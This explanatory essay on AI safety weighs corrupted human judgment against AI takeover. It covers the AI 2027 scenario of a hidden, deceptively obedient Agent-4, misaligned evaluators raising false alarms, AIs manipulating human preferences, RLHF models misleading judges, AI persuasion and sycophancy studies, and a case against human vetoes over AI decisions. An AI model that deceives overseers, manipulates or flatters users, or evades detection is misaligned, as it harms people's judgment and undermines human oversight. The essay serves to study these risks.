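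Companies also have commercial reasons to solve part of the problem, because a model that flatters its users or cheats on its tests is a nuisance in any research, including research on making models more capable. Carlsmith takes limited comfort from this. Researchers can repeat a training run that a mistake has spoiled, but they may not get a second try after relying on a flawed argument that a dangerous system is safe. The UK AI Security Institute likewise objects that alignment lacks safe feedback. Carlsmith also accepts that combining many kinds of evidence into an overall safety assessment is partly conceptual work, so the final decision about B depends on the kind of reasoning that people are worst at checking.

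In one online exchange about AI systems that care more about looking successful than about being successful, a sceptic asked why the "sloppiness" that ruins their safety research wouldn't also ruin any complicated plan to seize power. The sceptic noted that Elizabeth Holmes was competent enough to sustain a complex deception for years, but her product still never worked.

The reply was that whether a sloppy system would also plan a sloppy takeover depends on why it is sloppy. If it lacks skill, its takeover plan will probably be sloppy too. If it could do good work but has other aims, it will do good work whenever that serves them. People can check whether a robot army functions, so they can train systems to build a good one, but they can't easily check conceptual safety research, so systems might go on producing research that only looks good.

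The sceptic was not persuaded, arguing that equipping an army involves many tasks that are hard to check, such as buying from suppliers who may be running a scam, and that systems that cared mainly about appearances would fail at some of them. The defender was imagining systems far more capable than today's, and thought poor safety research and takeover would become dangers at different stages.

That difference in timing makes the sceptic's point less reassuring. Systems that are sloppy at everything can't take over, but people may already be relying on their safety research. By the time the systems are competent enough to take over, people may trust them because of that research. Bad safety work would still fail in practice, but it might fail by allowing a takeover.

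### Takeover before anyone sees it

If so, the contrast between a hidden failure and an open one depends on when people look. In the "Race" ending of *AI 2027*, the darker of its two endings, the point of no return comes months before anyone can see a takeover. Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* describes the situation at that point. Many thousands of copies of Agent-4, the leading company's AI system, are running in the company's data centres. Agent-4 outperforms humans at coding and computer security, helps to secure its own network and advises the company's leaders on strategy. The company then asks it to design and align its successor, Agent-5.

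In the Race ending, Agent-4 appears obedient but isn't. This takeover is "open" only in that people eventually recognise it, and until then it is as well hidden as any corrupted evaluation.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) recounts the "Slowdown" ending, in which the company learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether people recognise the misalignment while they can still act. If Agent-4's advice or security work weakened their ability to recognise it, corrupted judgment would be a stage of the takeover rather than a separate danger to compare with it.

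A scenario can show that a sequence of events is coherent, but not that it is likely. *AI 2027* aims at predictive accuracy but acknowledges that it depicts one of many possible futures. The sequence isn't inevitable either. Judgment could decay without any system seizing power, as in Christiano's world of misleading measures. A takeover could also begin with people who judged the danger correctly and accepted the risk. One reader of Kokotajlo's draft expected that it might well be right to hand trust to AI systems despite a serious chance that they were scheming, because the alternatives could be worse.

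The chance that corrupted judgment leads to a takeover doesn't make corrupted judgment graver than takeover itself. Let p be that chance, T the loss from a takeover, and C the loss from corrupted judgment that never leads to one. The expected loss from corrupted judgment is then pT + (1 − p)C, which exceeds T only if C is greater than T.

### Fear of successors

Takeover is less likely if a misaligned system would hesitate to build the more powerful system it needs to take over. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that such a system would have the same reason to fear its successor that humans have to fear AI, because it couldn't be sure of passing on its goals.

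He imagines an AI that makes paper clips and wants a more capable helper. If it gives the helper a copy of its goal, which is to make as many clips as possible itself, the two will compete for the same metal. The AI could instead have both systems work for a shared score, but it's possible that neither would care about the score. Suppose the first system was rewarded in training for bending metal and came to value bending. The helper might discover that casting clips is more efficient and come to value casting. It would then make more paper clips, but the first system would see it as a dangerous failure.

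Researchers have seen simple systems learn the wrong goal in this way. Salib cites an experiment in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests with keys. Chests always outnumbered keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, though half were useless.

Salib thinks that whether a system would act on this fear depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger in improved systems, and aligning them with its own goals. A system that recognises the danger before it can align its successors will wait until it has solved alignment, but if it can align them first, it never has a reason to stop improving itself. Salib thinks recognising the danger is the easiest of the three and alignment the hardest. He therefore predicts that progress will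 stall for a time at roughly human level, at least if the decision is up to the AI systems.

Humans have the same reasons for caution and continue anyway, partly because each company fears that another will go first. AI systems might face the same pressure, because even if 99 of 100 refused to build a successor, the last could still build one. Salib replies that AI systems can cooperate more easily than people can. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* similarly suggests that other parties might trust AI systems in negotiations because those parties can inspect the systems' "source-code". A reader objected that today's systems are grown through training rather than constructed, and can't interpret their own workings any better than a human can interpret neurons.

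Some systems might not fear their successors, either because they expect them to pursue the same goals or because they value faster progress more than their own survival. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* argues that most such systems would be making a mistake. Claude already helps to build its successors, but this is only weak evidence against Salib's argument, which concerns systems that have their own goals and recognise the danger.

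Fear of its successors would not necessarily slow a misaligned system down either. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* agrees that such systems would have this worry, but says they would probably still have to improve much faster and further to disempower humanity before people detected them.

Salib's argument implies that if a laboratory asked A to judge B, a misaligned A that feared B would have a reason to raise an alarm, even a false one. If A stayed silent, B might be sound, or A might have shaped B to share its own goals and so have nothing to fear, and the staff couldn't tell which from the silence alone.

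### Getting the decisions back

A loss of power would be less grave if it were temporary. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* considers several reasons why AI systems might return decisions to humans. They might conclude that people had handed over control by mistake, perhaps without broad enough agreement or because people had overestimated the outside dangers. They might finish a limited job and return control before the next phase. They might find that they had to become more capable to continue, but couldn't make themselves trustworthy at that level. They might know that they were misaligned and still be honest enough to step down, or notice misaligned values spreading among them and step down before adopting those values themselves.

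These reasons to hand power back mostly apply to systems that received it from people and still care what those people would want. A system that seized power by deceit is unlikely to care as much about returning it. The chance that a system will return power therefore gives more hope of undoing a handoff than of undoing a takeover.

The essay considers handback likely enough that people shouldn't dismantle their own decision-making institutions. A reader thought keeping the institutions was not enough, because an institution can survive formally while its members lose the skill to run anything. The reader argued that people learn to judge difficult work by doing similar work themselves, and that they tend to hand over the most demanding decisions first. Their reviews could still sound competent long after they had lost the ability to produce such work. If the AI systems performed well, nothing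 would expose the loss, and keeping people in practice would look like a waste of money.

So damaged judgment could make a reversible loss of power permanent, even if every AI system involved were willing to step aside. The later part of *AI 2027*'s Slowdown ending, as Kokotajlo describes it in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, suggests how. By July 2028, a human Oversight Committee still has formal authority over the American AI systems. When it used to object, the AI patiently explained why it was wrong, and the committee always came to agree, so objecting had only wasted time. It has since stopped. If the systems handed back the decisions that month, the committee would have to manage a complex treaty with China that an AI system negotiated and put into effect on its own.

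## Whether a failure that people come to endorse is still a failure

Both views so far depend on somebody being able to tell a bad outcome from a good one. People who hold a third view doubt this. They argue that if people come to live in a way they would once have refused, and approve of it after thinking it over, outsiders who call it a failure need to give a reason. The people who live that way know more about it than outsiders do, and outsiders have often mistaken unfamiliar customs for corruption.

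An endorsed failure is an outcome that people would have rejected beforehand but approve of afterwards because the process that led to it changed their judgment. Much moral progress also fits this description. Most European men in 1800 would have rejected a society in which women vote. Their descendants approve of it because two centuries of argument and experience changed their minds.

If the standard is what people think now, moral progress looks like corruption, because it ends with people approving of things they used to reject. But if the standard is what they will think later, completely successful manipulation counts as acceptable, because its victims will say they are glad it happened.

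*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. She may simply have changed her mind, but the assistant may also have influenced her. Suppose the developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about health pleases her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then eat badly and be sincerely content, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

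### The fox and the grapes

Philosophers were arguing about such cases long before AI assistants existed. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) discusses the fable of a hungry fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He calls this an adaptive preference, one that has changed to fit what is available. In the title chapter, he uses the idea against utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. On their account, keeping the fox away from the grapes does him no harm because he thinks they are sour, even though he thinks so only because he can't have them.

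In his preface to a later edition of Elster's book, Richard Holton identifies two faults in the utilitarian account. First, if preferences could adapt without limit, people would end up satisfied whatever anyone did, so their satisfaction couldn't guide a decision. Second, the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he adjusted to not having them.

Adapting one's preferences isn't always a mistake. A Stoic may train himself to want only what he can have, knowing what he is doing and why. Elster calls this character planning and has no objection to it. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) goes further and argues that many preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational. It distinguishes good adaptive preferences from bad ones by how the person appraises them, which fits the third view well.

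But the same process can also shape the appraisal. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) discusses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman who grew up believing that she must obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also strongly wishes she didn't have such disobedient desires. If her appraisal of her own desires settled the matter, she ought to suppress her reluctance, even though the same upbringing probably produced that appraisal.

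Colburn's answer is to look for covert influence, which explains a person's preference only as long as it stays hidden from her. In an example he borrows, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice. The audience wants ice cream in the interval and assumes this is because ice cream is nice. A woman who learns about the frames may find her own reasons for wanting some, or she may come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. In either case, the frames no longer explain a sincere preference.

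The fox is in the same position. He can't keep thinking the grapes are sour once he knows that he thinks so only because they are out of reach. Hunger also arises without conscious thought, but people still feel it after learning how it works. So outsiders do have a reason they can give to a contented population, which is that its people would stop being content if they learned where their contentment came from.

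### Approval that somebody arranged

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the best-known argument that contentment isn't enough. He imagines a machine that can give people any experience they like. A customer floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain and believes she is writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years she comes out briefly to choose the next two years of experiences. Nozick thinks people would refuse a lifetime of this because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if they do.

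The woman in the tank approves of her life because she is wrong about what is happening. People who have given up elections know that they no longer vote, so they are more like the same woman during her few hours outside, when she knows everything about the tank. If she climbs back in, Nozick can say that she is wrong about what matters, but not that anyone has deceived her. She might reply that he prefers the outside only because he has always lived there.

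Writers on free will have designed cases in which nobody holds a false belief. In Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Ann is a philosopher who became devoted to her work through years of her own choices. Her colleague Beth is more easygoing until their dean has her brainwashed overnight to make her as productive as Ann. Beth examines her new values the next day and endorses them wholeheartedly. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, although they now have the same values, feel the same way about them, and differ only in how they acquired them.

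Derk Pereboom's *Living Without Free Will* (2001) makes that difference harder to rely on. It describes four cases in which Professor Plum commits a murder for selfish reasons that he endorses. In the first, neuroscientists control his thoughts directly. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly, and in the third, his family and community trained him to. In the fourth, he is an ordinary person in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom judges that Plum is not responsible in the first case and finds no difference between neighbouring cases that would make him responsible in the next, so he concludes that Plum is responsible in none of them. Some critics reason from the last case back to the first and accept that even the manipulated Plum could be responsible.

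Most people who prefer elections learned to as children from the adults around them. If outside influence were enough to discredit approval, it would discredit theirs too. Mele and Pereboom are also writing about autonomy and responsibility, not about whether a life goes well. Beth's brainwashing is a good reason to distrust her claim that she is better off, but the claim could still be true.

### Choosing for later selves

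L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices that change the person who makes them. In one example, a woman has a chance to become a vampire. Her friends have done it and love it, but they tell her that no human can understand what it is like. She can't compare the two lives in advance, because becoming a vampire would teach her something she can't learn any other way and change what she cares about. Her friends' testimony is of limited use, since they have already changed. Paul suggests that instead of trying to compare the lives, she ask whether she wants to discover who she would become.

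A person can reasonably take that leap for herself, but a majority that voted to give up elections would also be taking it for everyone who voted against.

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) gives past, present and future selves a share in the decision. Roughly, the chooser scores each possible future by a weighted average of how the selves in it value it. The same method could be applied to a whole population. In an invented example, present citizens give a future with elections 7 and a future with AI arbitration 4. Later citizens would give elections 7 if elections continued, but would give arbitration 9 if it replaced them. With equal weights, elections score 7 and arbitration 6.5. Arbitration scores higher if present citizens have less than 40% of the weight.

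The result depends heavily on the weights, and no formula supplies the right ones. If the AI system could also make later citizens more enthusiastic, so that they gave arbitration 11 instead of 9, arbitration would win at equal weights, by 7.5 to 7, without governing any better. Using an average that counts future selves is a sensible way to plan one's own life, but it doesn't protect against someone who can control how pleased those selves will be.

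### When an AI system can change the standard

Carroll and colleagues show how an AI system could learn to do this without anyone intending it. In the usual model of a system that learns from rewards, the system takes actions, its actions change the state of the world, and a fixed function assigns each step a reward. Training looks for the behaviour with the highest expected total. Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind, θ, which covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world. The designers must then decide which state of mind should judge each step. Three natural choices over H steps are:

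- the initial self judges everything: Σ R_θ₀(step t)
- each self judges its own moment: Σ R_θₜ(step t)
- the final self judges everything: Σ R_θ_H(step t)

In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He hates the first one, which scores −100, but likes each later one, which scores 100. If each step is scored by the preferences Bob has at the time, the total over n steps is −100 + 100(n − 1), which is 0 after two steps and 100 after three. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him. If every step is scored by his final preferences, one step is enough, because only the converted Bob's opinion counts.

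If Bob's initial self judges everything, the system leaves him alone. But if he started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, and if he somehow recovers, it will convert him back.

Readers are likely to side with the Bob who hasn't seen any conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers also fit a story in which the influence seems desirable, such as one about a boy who hates his first piano lesson and loves all the later ones. One therefore can't tell from the numbers whether somebody has corrupted Bob or educated him.

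Carroll and colleagues also liken the final-self objective to a standard way of training chatbots, in which people compare answers after reading them. Unless developers take special care, a model can earn a better rating by flattering the rater or hiding information. The paper's examples are deliberately simple and assume that designers know exactly how people's preferences change. That makes the result more worrying, because even with that knowledge designers still face the problem of whom to satisfy.

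### Four tests on one country

Imagine a country in which an AI system begins by arbitrating planning disputes and later settles taxes and budgets. At first, 80% of citizens want elections to have the last word. Twenty years later, 80% prefer arbitration, and parliament abolishes elections. Three different histories could produce those polls:

- **Open argument.** Citizens followed the system's rulings, heard good arguments on both sides and changed their minds.
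- **Filtered news.** The system also selected the political news, and it left out its own mistakes while dwelling on those of politicians.
- **Resignation.** Nobody hid anything, but citizens came to believe that elections were finished whatever they did, and gradually stopped wanting them.

One test is whether people would have approved of the outcome beforehand. By this test, arbitration is a failure in all three histories, because the original citizens would have rejected it. An advantage of the test is that nothing the system does later can change what those citizens thought. But it fails to distinguish twenty years of honest argument from twenty years of filtered news, and it entrenches whatever people believed at the start. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that serves the initial wishes of a user called Charlie. If he begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought,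 the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would have come to question them.

Approval beforehand doesn't even reliably prevent later misery. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. A country could likewise vote for arbitration and then find it unbearable.

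If the test is whether people approve afterwards, arbitration is a success in all three histories. This test uses experience that the original citizens didn't have. But it can't distinguish learning from manipulation, and it may give no guidance on which system to choose. If elections had continued, 80% of citizens might now approve of elections, in which case either system would pass.

A third possibility is to ask whether someone who knew how the change came about would approve of that process. Citizens who changed their minds through open argument could learn everything about how it happened and have no reason to reconsider. If the citizens with filtered news learned what the system had left out, many would have to think again. The resigned citizens resemble the fox, since they would find it hard to go on believing that elections are worthless once they saw that they believe it only because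 they can't have elections. They might still find other reasons to prefer arbitration, in which case that preference would pass the test.

The last test measures outcomes such as health, poverty, corruption and wrongful rulings, rather than approval. It can show that a population is content even though its circumstances are bad. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes this as subjective wellbeing higher than a person's objective circumstances warrant. If the system governs equally well in all three histories, arbitration passes this test in each of them, including the one with filtered news.

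But somebody has to draw up the list of benefits. Arbitration fails immediately if the list includes the power to dismiss a government, and may pass easily otherwise. Carroll and colleagues find the same difficulty when designers pick one "privileged" reward function as the correct one. That is fine if they pick well, but picking requires the moral judgment that the test was supposed to replace. There is also a risk that the arbitration system itself would collect the statistics.

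| Test | Open argument | Filtered news | Resignation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Approval afterwards | Success | Success | Success |
| Approval by someone informed of the process | Success | Probably failure | Probably failure |
| Benefit apart from approval | Success if the system governs well | Success if the system governs well | Success if the system governs well |

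A cautious designer might try to satisfy everyone at once. Carroll and colleagues propose a rule on which an AI system may influence people only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every self they could become:

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every reachable θ

EU_θ is the expected total reward, judged by the standards of state of mind θ. The rule would allow a system to teach people to read, provided no possible later self would regret it. In Bob's case, only doing nothing is certain to qualify. In the arbitration country, the citizens who want elections could block the change in all three histories. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including this one, and find that each either risks encouraging undesirable influence or is impractically cautious.

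### Who counts as fully informed

Only informed approval distinguishes the three histories, so it matters who approves. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the theory that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of that person would value, such as one who knew all the facts and had thought about them for as long as necessary.

Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, and says it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead. He can't explain why in terms the ordinary Joe would understand. He may be seeing something precious, or his values may have gone badly wrong. Carlsmith sees no obvious way to tell which.

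Information can also change people in ways they don't want. One of Carlsmith's examples is a novel with no false statements that reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. He calls this brainwashing, though after reading the novel he would call it an insight. It isn't clear whether his "fully informed" self would have read it.

If the altruist decided for himself which kinds of reflection to trust, he couldn't discover that he had trusted the wrong kind. If he left that decision to his idealized self, he would first need to know how to idealize himself. A process also isn't trustworthy just because the person it produces approves of it. As Carlsmith notes, someone brainwashed into valuing only paper clips could well describe the brainwashing as seeing the light.

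The citizens with filtered news might similarly say, when they learned about the filter, that it had spared them noise and led them to the right view. For an independent check, the country could bring in observers from a neighbour that had kept its elections. The arbitration system wouldn't have shaped their judgment, though they would have prejudices from their own upbringing. One reader of Carlsmith's essay preferred to idealize in small steps, with each version of a person approving the next. That would give citizens a chance to object every year, but a filter that changed their views slowly enough could pass every time.

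Carlsmith also considers a more practical test, which is whether the same method could have convinced people of anything. The news filter could have turned citizens against arbitration just as easily, whereas good rulings and open argument probably couldn't have. The test would wrongly flag people's attachment to whichever town they were born in, which seems harmless, and it would miss the egoist novel if the novel works only because of what it argues. Still, investigators could apply the test without first settling what a good society is.

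The test also shows when approval counts as evidence. Like a damaged evaluator's silence, approval isn't evidence if it would come whether the system governed well or badly. But if a majority would approve of a good system nine times out of ten and of a bad one only three times out of ten, its approval triples the odds that the system is good. This reasoning works for questions whose answers don't depend on anyone's approval, such as whether the system takes bribes. It doesn't settle what people should ultimately value. Carlsmith doubts that any idealized self can settle that for them, and thinks they have to decide for themselves which of their possible selves to listen to.

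That partly supports the third view. Outsiders can't claim to speak for the citizens' true selves, but the citizens' contentment doesn't settle whether this is a failure, especially if somebody else arranged it.

### Leaving the question to reflective machines

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a personal guest post for the research organisation Forethought, defends the boldest version of the third view. It argues that people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that think carefully about ethics and change their values as they learn. Such systems could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and much faster. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the systems' conclusions may look bizarre, but thinks people should probably follow them anyway.

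The author doesn't propose doing this with today's systems. People should first have strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming. The systems should also have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, show real ability in philosophy, have no wish to lock in their current values, and have a record of good decisions when less was at stake.

The author responds to the fear of alien values with several arguments. One is that values will change greatly over long periods unless somebody locks them in. Few people would want to live by values that the ancient Egyptians had made permanent, and later generations may feel the same about ours. The author also suggests a deal in which humans keep control of the solar system while AI systems decide what to do with the rest of space.

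The argument from change works well against people who want to preserve present values forever, but less well against those who accept change and care how it happens. If one kind of AI system guides the change, there may be no outsiders left to object the way doctors and scientists objected to tobacco.

The author also argues that people already have reason to do what they would want on reflection. Someone about to drink a glass of poison has reason to stop, even if she doesn't know about the poison, because she would stop if she did. But she already wants to stay alive, and learning about the poison would only help her do that. Galaxy Joe's patterns of light don't serve anything that the ordinary Joe already wants. Carlsmith draws this distinction himself, and thinks idealization seems more trustworthy than it is because people confuse it with correcting simple mistakes about how to get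 what they want.

The essay also considers how anyone would know that an AI system had found something truly valuable and not just something it happened to like. Its answer is to ask the AI, once people have good evidence of its ability in philosophy. They could get that evidence by using benchmarks and by asking professional philosophers whether the system is better at philosophy than the best humans.

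Somebody would have to check the system's reflection too. If philosophers check it by their present views, they may reject the surprising conclusions that the handoff was meant to produce. If they check it after long conversations with the system, its influence may have shaped their approval. If another AI system does the checking, people need a reason to trust that system. Bentham's Bulldog suggests, as a safeguard against power grabs, that governments could require the leading models from rival companies to agree, with outside investigators watching for collusion. That would help against a fault in one company's model, but not against an error that all the models had learned from similar training data.

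The author also argues against a human veto, comparing it to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But a beginner who understands none of Carlsen's moves can still see that he wins, and ethics has no comparable result to show that an alien conclusion was right.

A more promising safeguard in the essay is to make an early handoff reversible through a legal process, something like a constitutional convention. This would protect people who came to regret their decision, but in the country with filtered news, citizens could call a convention and 80% of them would vote to leave things as they are.

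## Evidence that AI changes how people judge

The example of the country with filtered news depends on the assumption that an AI system can change how people think and that the change will last. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption, but their experiments measure three different effects that people often confuse.

Suppose a member of the laboratory staff accepts a wrong summary from A. She is now mistaken about one answer, and a colleague can correct her by showing her the original record. She might also come to trust A more than its accuracy justifies, perhaps because its summaries are pleasant to read, and check fewer of them as a result. Or she might lose some of her ability to recognise faults, and do worse than she used to even when A is switched off.

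Only a lasting change in people's standards or skills is epistemic corruption in the strict sense. It is also the hardest effect to demonstrate, because researchers have to test people without the AI before and after they have used it, and keep testing long enough to rule out a temporary effect. Few studies do this. The other two effects still matter, since someone who trusts the AI too much will stop checking its work and may eventually forget how.

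### Approving wrong answers

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model learns to give answers that the second one scores highly. If people give high ratings to wrong answers that sound right, this training can reward a model for sounding right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on small language models that are now long out of date. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle. The researchers drew 250 questions for each task. They hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers, with three minutes for each. Another 10 people,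 all students of computing or electronics, had ten minutes to judge each program. Judges earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether the work came from a model before or after RLHF.

After RLHF, the judges approved between 6 and 14 percentage points more of the models' work, though the work was hardly more accurate. They also caught far fewer of the wrong answers:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers caught, before → after RLHF | Judges' overall error rate, before → after RLHF |
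|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from a model of careful human judges | 59% → 35% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, reward from a model of public votes on chatbots | 53% → 30% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 70% → 52% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In the first of these settings, the judges did worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF than on the earlier ones, so laziness doesn't explain their errors. After training, the reading model invented authoritative-sounding statistics, and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves halfway through. The faulty programs became harder to read and often passed every test a judge thought to write.

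The judges' sensitivity fell because RLHF had made the faults harder to see, not because the judges themselves had changed. If they had gone back to the untrained model's answers the next day, they would presumably have caught as many faults as before.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It identified a deliberately sabotaged model's output almost perfectly, but did little better than guessing on their own models. So a detector that finds sabotage may miss errors that training has accidentally made convincing.

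Later work cast doubt on how the experiment produced its misleading models. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut off the passages the model was supposed to read after 482 tokens (words or parts of words), when they averaged about 5,000. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model that gave out the rewards was given none of the passage. A model trained this way can still learn to sound right, even though it can't learn to answer correctly. When the critics reran the original training, the model ended up giving the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

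Chandna and colleagues then let both models see the full passage, which meant switching to a newer base model. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passage again but kept the newer model, it learned little, but the earlier pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not reappear, so the original result seems fragile. But they reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the part with human judges. In the programming task, the software cut off only about a third of the problems.

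*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They point out that many companies also can't afford to train on long texts, and that real supervisors don't have time to read everything a model has read. That is true of many workplaces, but the 2024 paper presented its training as standard practice and, according to the critics, never mentioned the cuts.

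The experiment still shows that people can become much worse at catching errors when a model has learned to please a badly informed judge, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect. The critics accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback.

### Changing people's opinions

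Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, made some of the measurements missing from the debate over Kokotajlo's persuasion tools. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

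The most effective of eight instructions to the model was to supply facts and evidence. It shifted people's views by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than one point.

Whatever made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when told to supply facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, since one model became no more convincing when told to make things up. Accuracy may have fallen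 because a model trying to fit 25 claims into a conversation of about nine minutes runs out of good ones.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set newer models against human persuaders, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Nobody told these people whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The AI moved opinions further than every group of humans did:

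- by 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public
- by 5.6 points more than the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants
- by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers
- by 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions

The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, didn't significantly improve their results. The AI normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed.

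In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to a persuasive AI gave 21.3 pence more than people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral, while those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more.

These results don't show that the AI impaired anyone's judgment. Most political questions have no established right answer, and a person who changes her mind on hearing good evidence has judged well. The more worrying finding is that the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also associated with about as much persuasion as true ones. But participants were probably no better at spotting falsehoods before they met the AI, so their sensitivity was low from the start, as with the laboratory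 that tests only in English.

Most of the persuasion also wore off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the later experiments rated their opinions again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation test, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

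A single conversation is a poor model of someone who consults an AI every day, though. Suppose one conversation a month shifts a person's opinion by 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. If the effects add up, her opinion will eventually be about 7 points from its original position just before each conversation and about 17 points from it just after. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, fade or strengthen one another.

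AI's ability to produce relevant facts quickly can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had about 2,200 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. This is the best evidence that an AI can make people's beliefs more accurate for some time. But Costello and others reported in 2026 that language models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories, so the benefit depends on what the model is told to argue.

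### Flattery and unearned trust

An AI system can also win trust by telling people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, began by measuring how common it is. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, using only cases where the forum had voted that they were. On average, eleven leading models told posters they were not at fault in 51% of these cases.

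The researchers then ran two experiments to test how such answers affect people. In the first, 804 participants imagined being someone in one of these disputes and read an AI's answer that sided with either that person or the forum. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with an AI that was either flattering or more frank.

People who got flattering answers rated themselves more in the right on a seven-point scale, by about two points in the imagined disputes and one point in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends, by 1.45 and 0.49 points respectively. In both experiments, they rated the answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. The effects held when the researchers controlled for personality and attitudes to AI, so they weren't confined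 to unusually gullible people.

In the imagined disputes, this extra trust was unearned, because participants placed it in the model that had contradicted the forum's verdict. The real conflicts are harder to assess, since no outsider had judged who was right, and some participants may have deserved the reassurance. Both experiments compare one AI with another, so they don't show how much the flattering model raised people's confidence and how much the franker one lowered it. Participants answered immediately afterwards, so the results don't show whether they felt the same a week later, or whether those who said they would return did so.

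People's preference for flattery is a problem for developers who train models on users' ratings, as OpenAI found with an update to GPT-4o in 2025. It could also be a problem for the laboratory. But a safety researcher who asks A whether B is dangerous has less personal stake in the answer than someone asking whether he was wrong to shout at his sister, so the effect may not be the same size.

### When people check an AI's work

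Trusting a system is a mistake only when people trust it more than its reliability justifies. If A is right far more often than the staff, they will usually do better by accepting its answers. The difficulty is noticing when A is wrong, and how well people do this varies a good deal with the kind of help they get.

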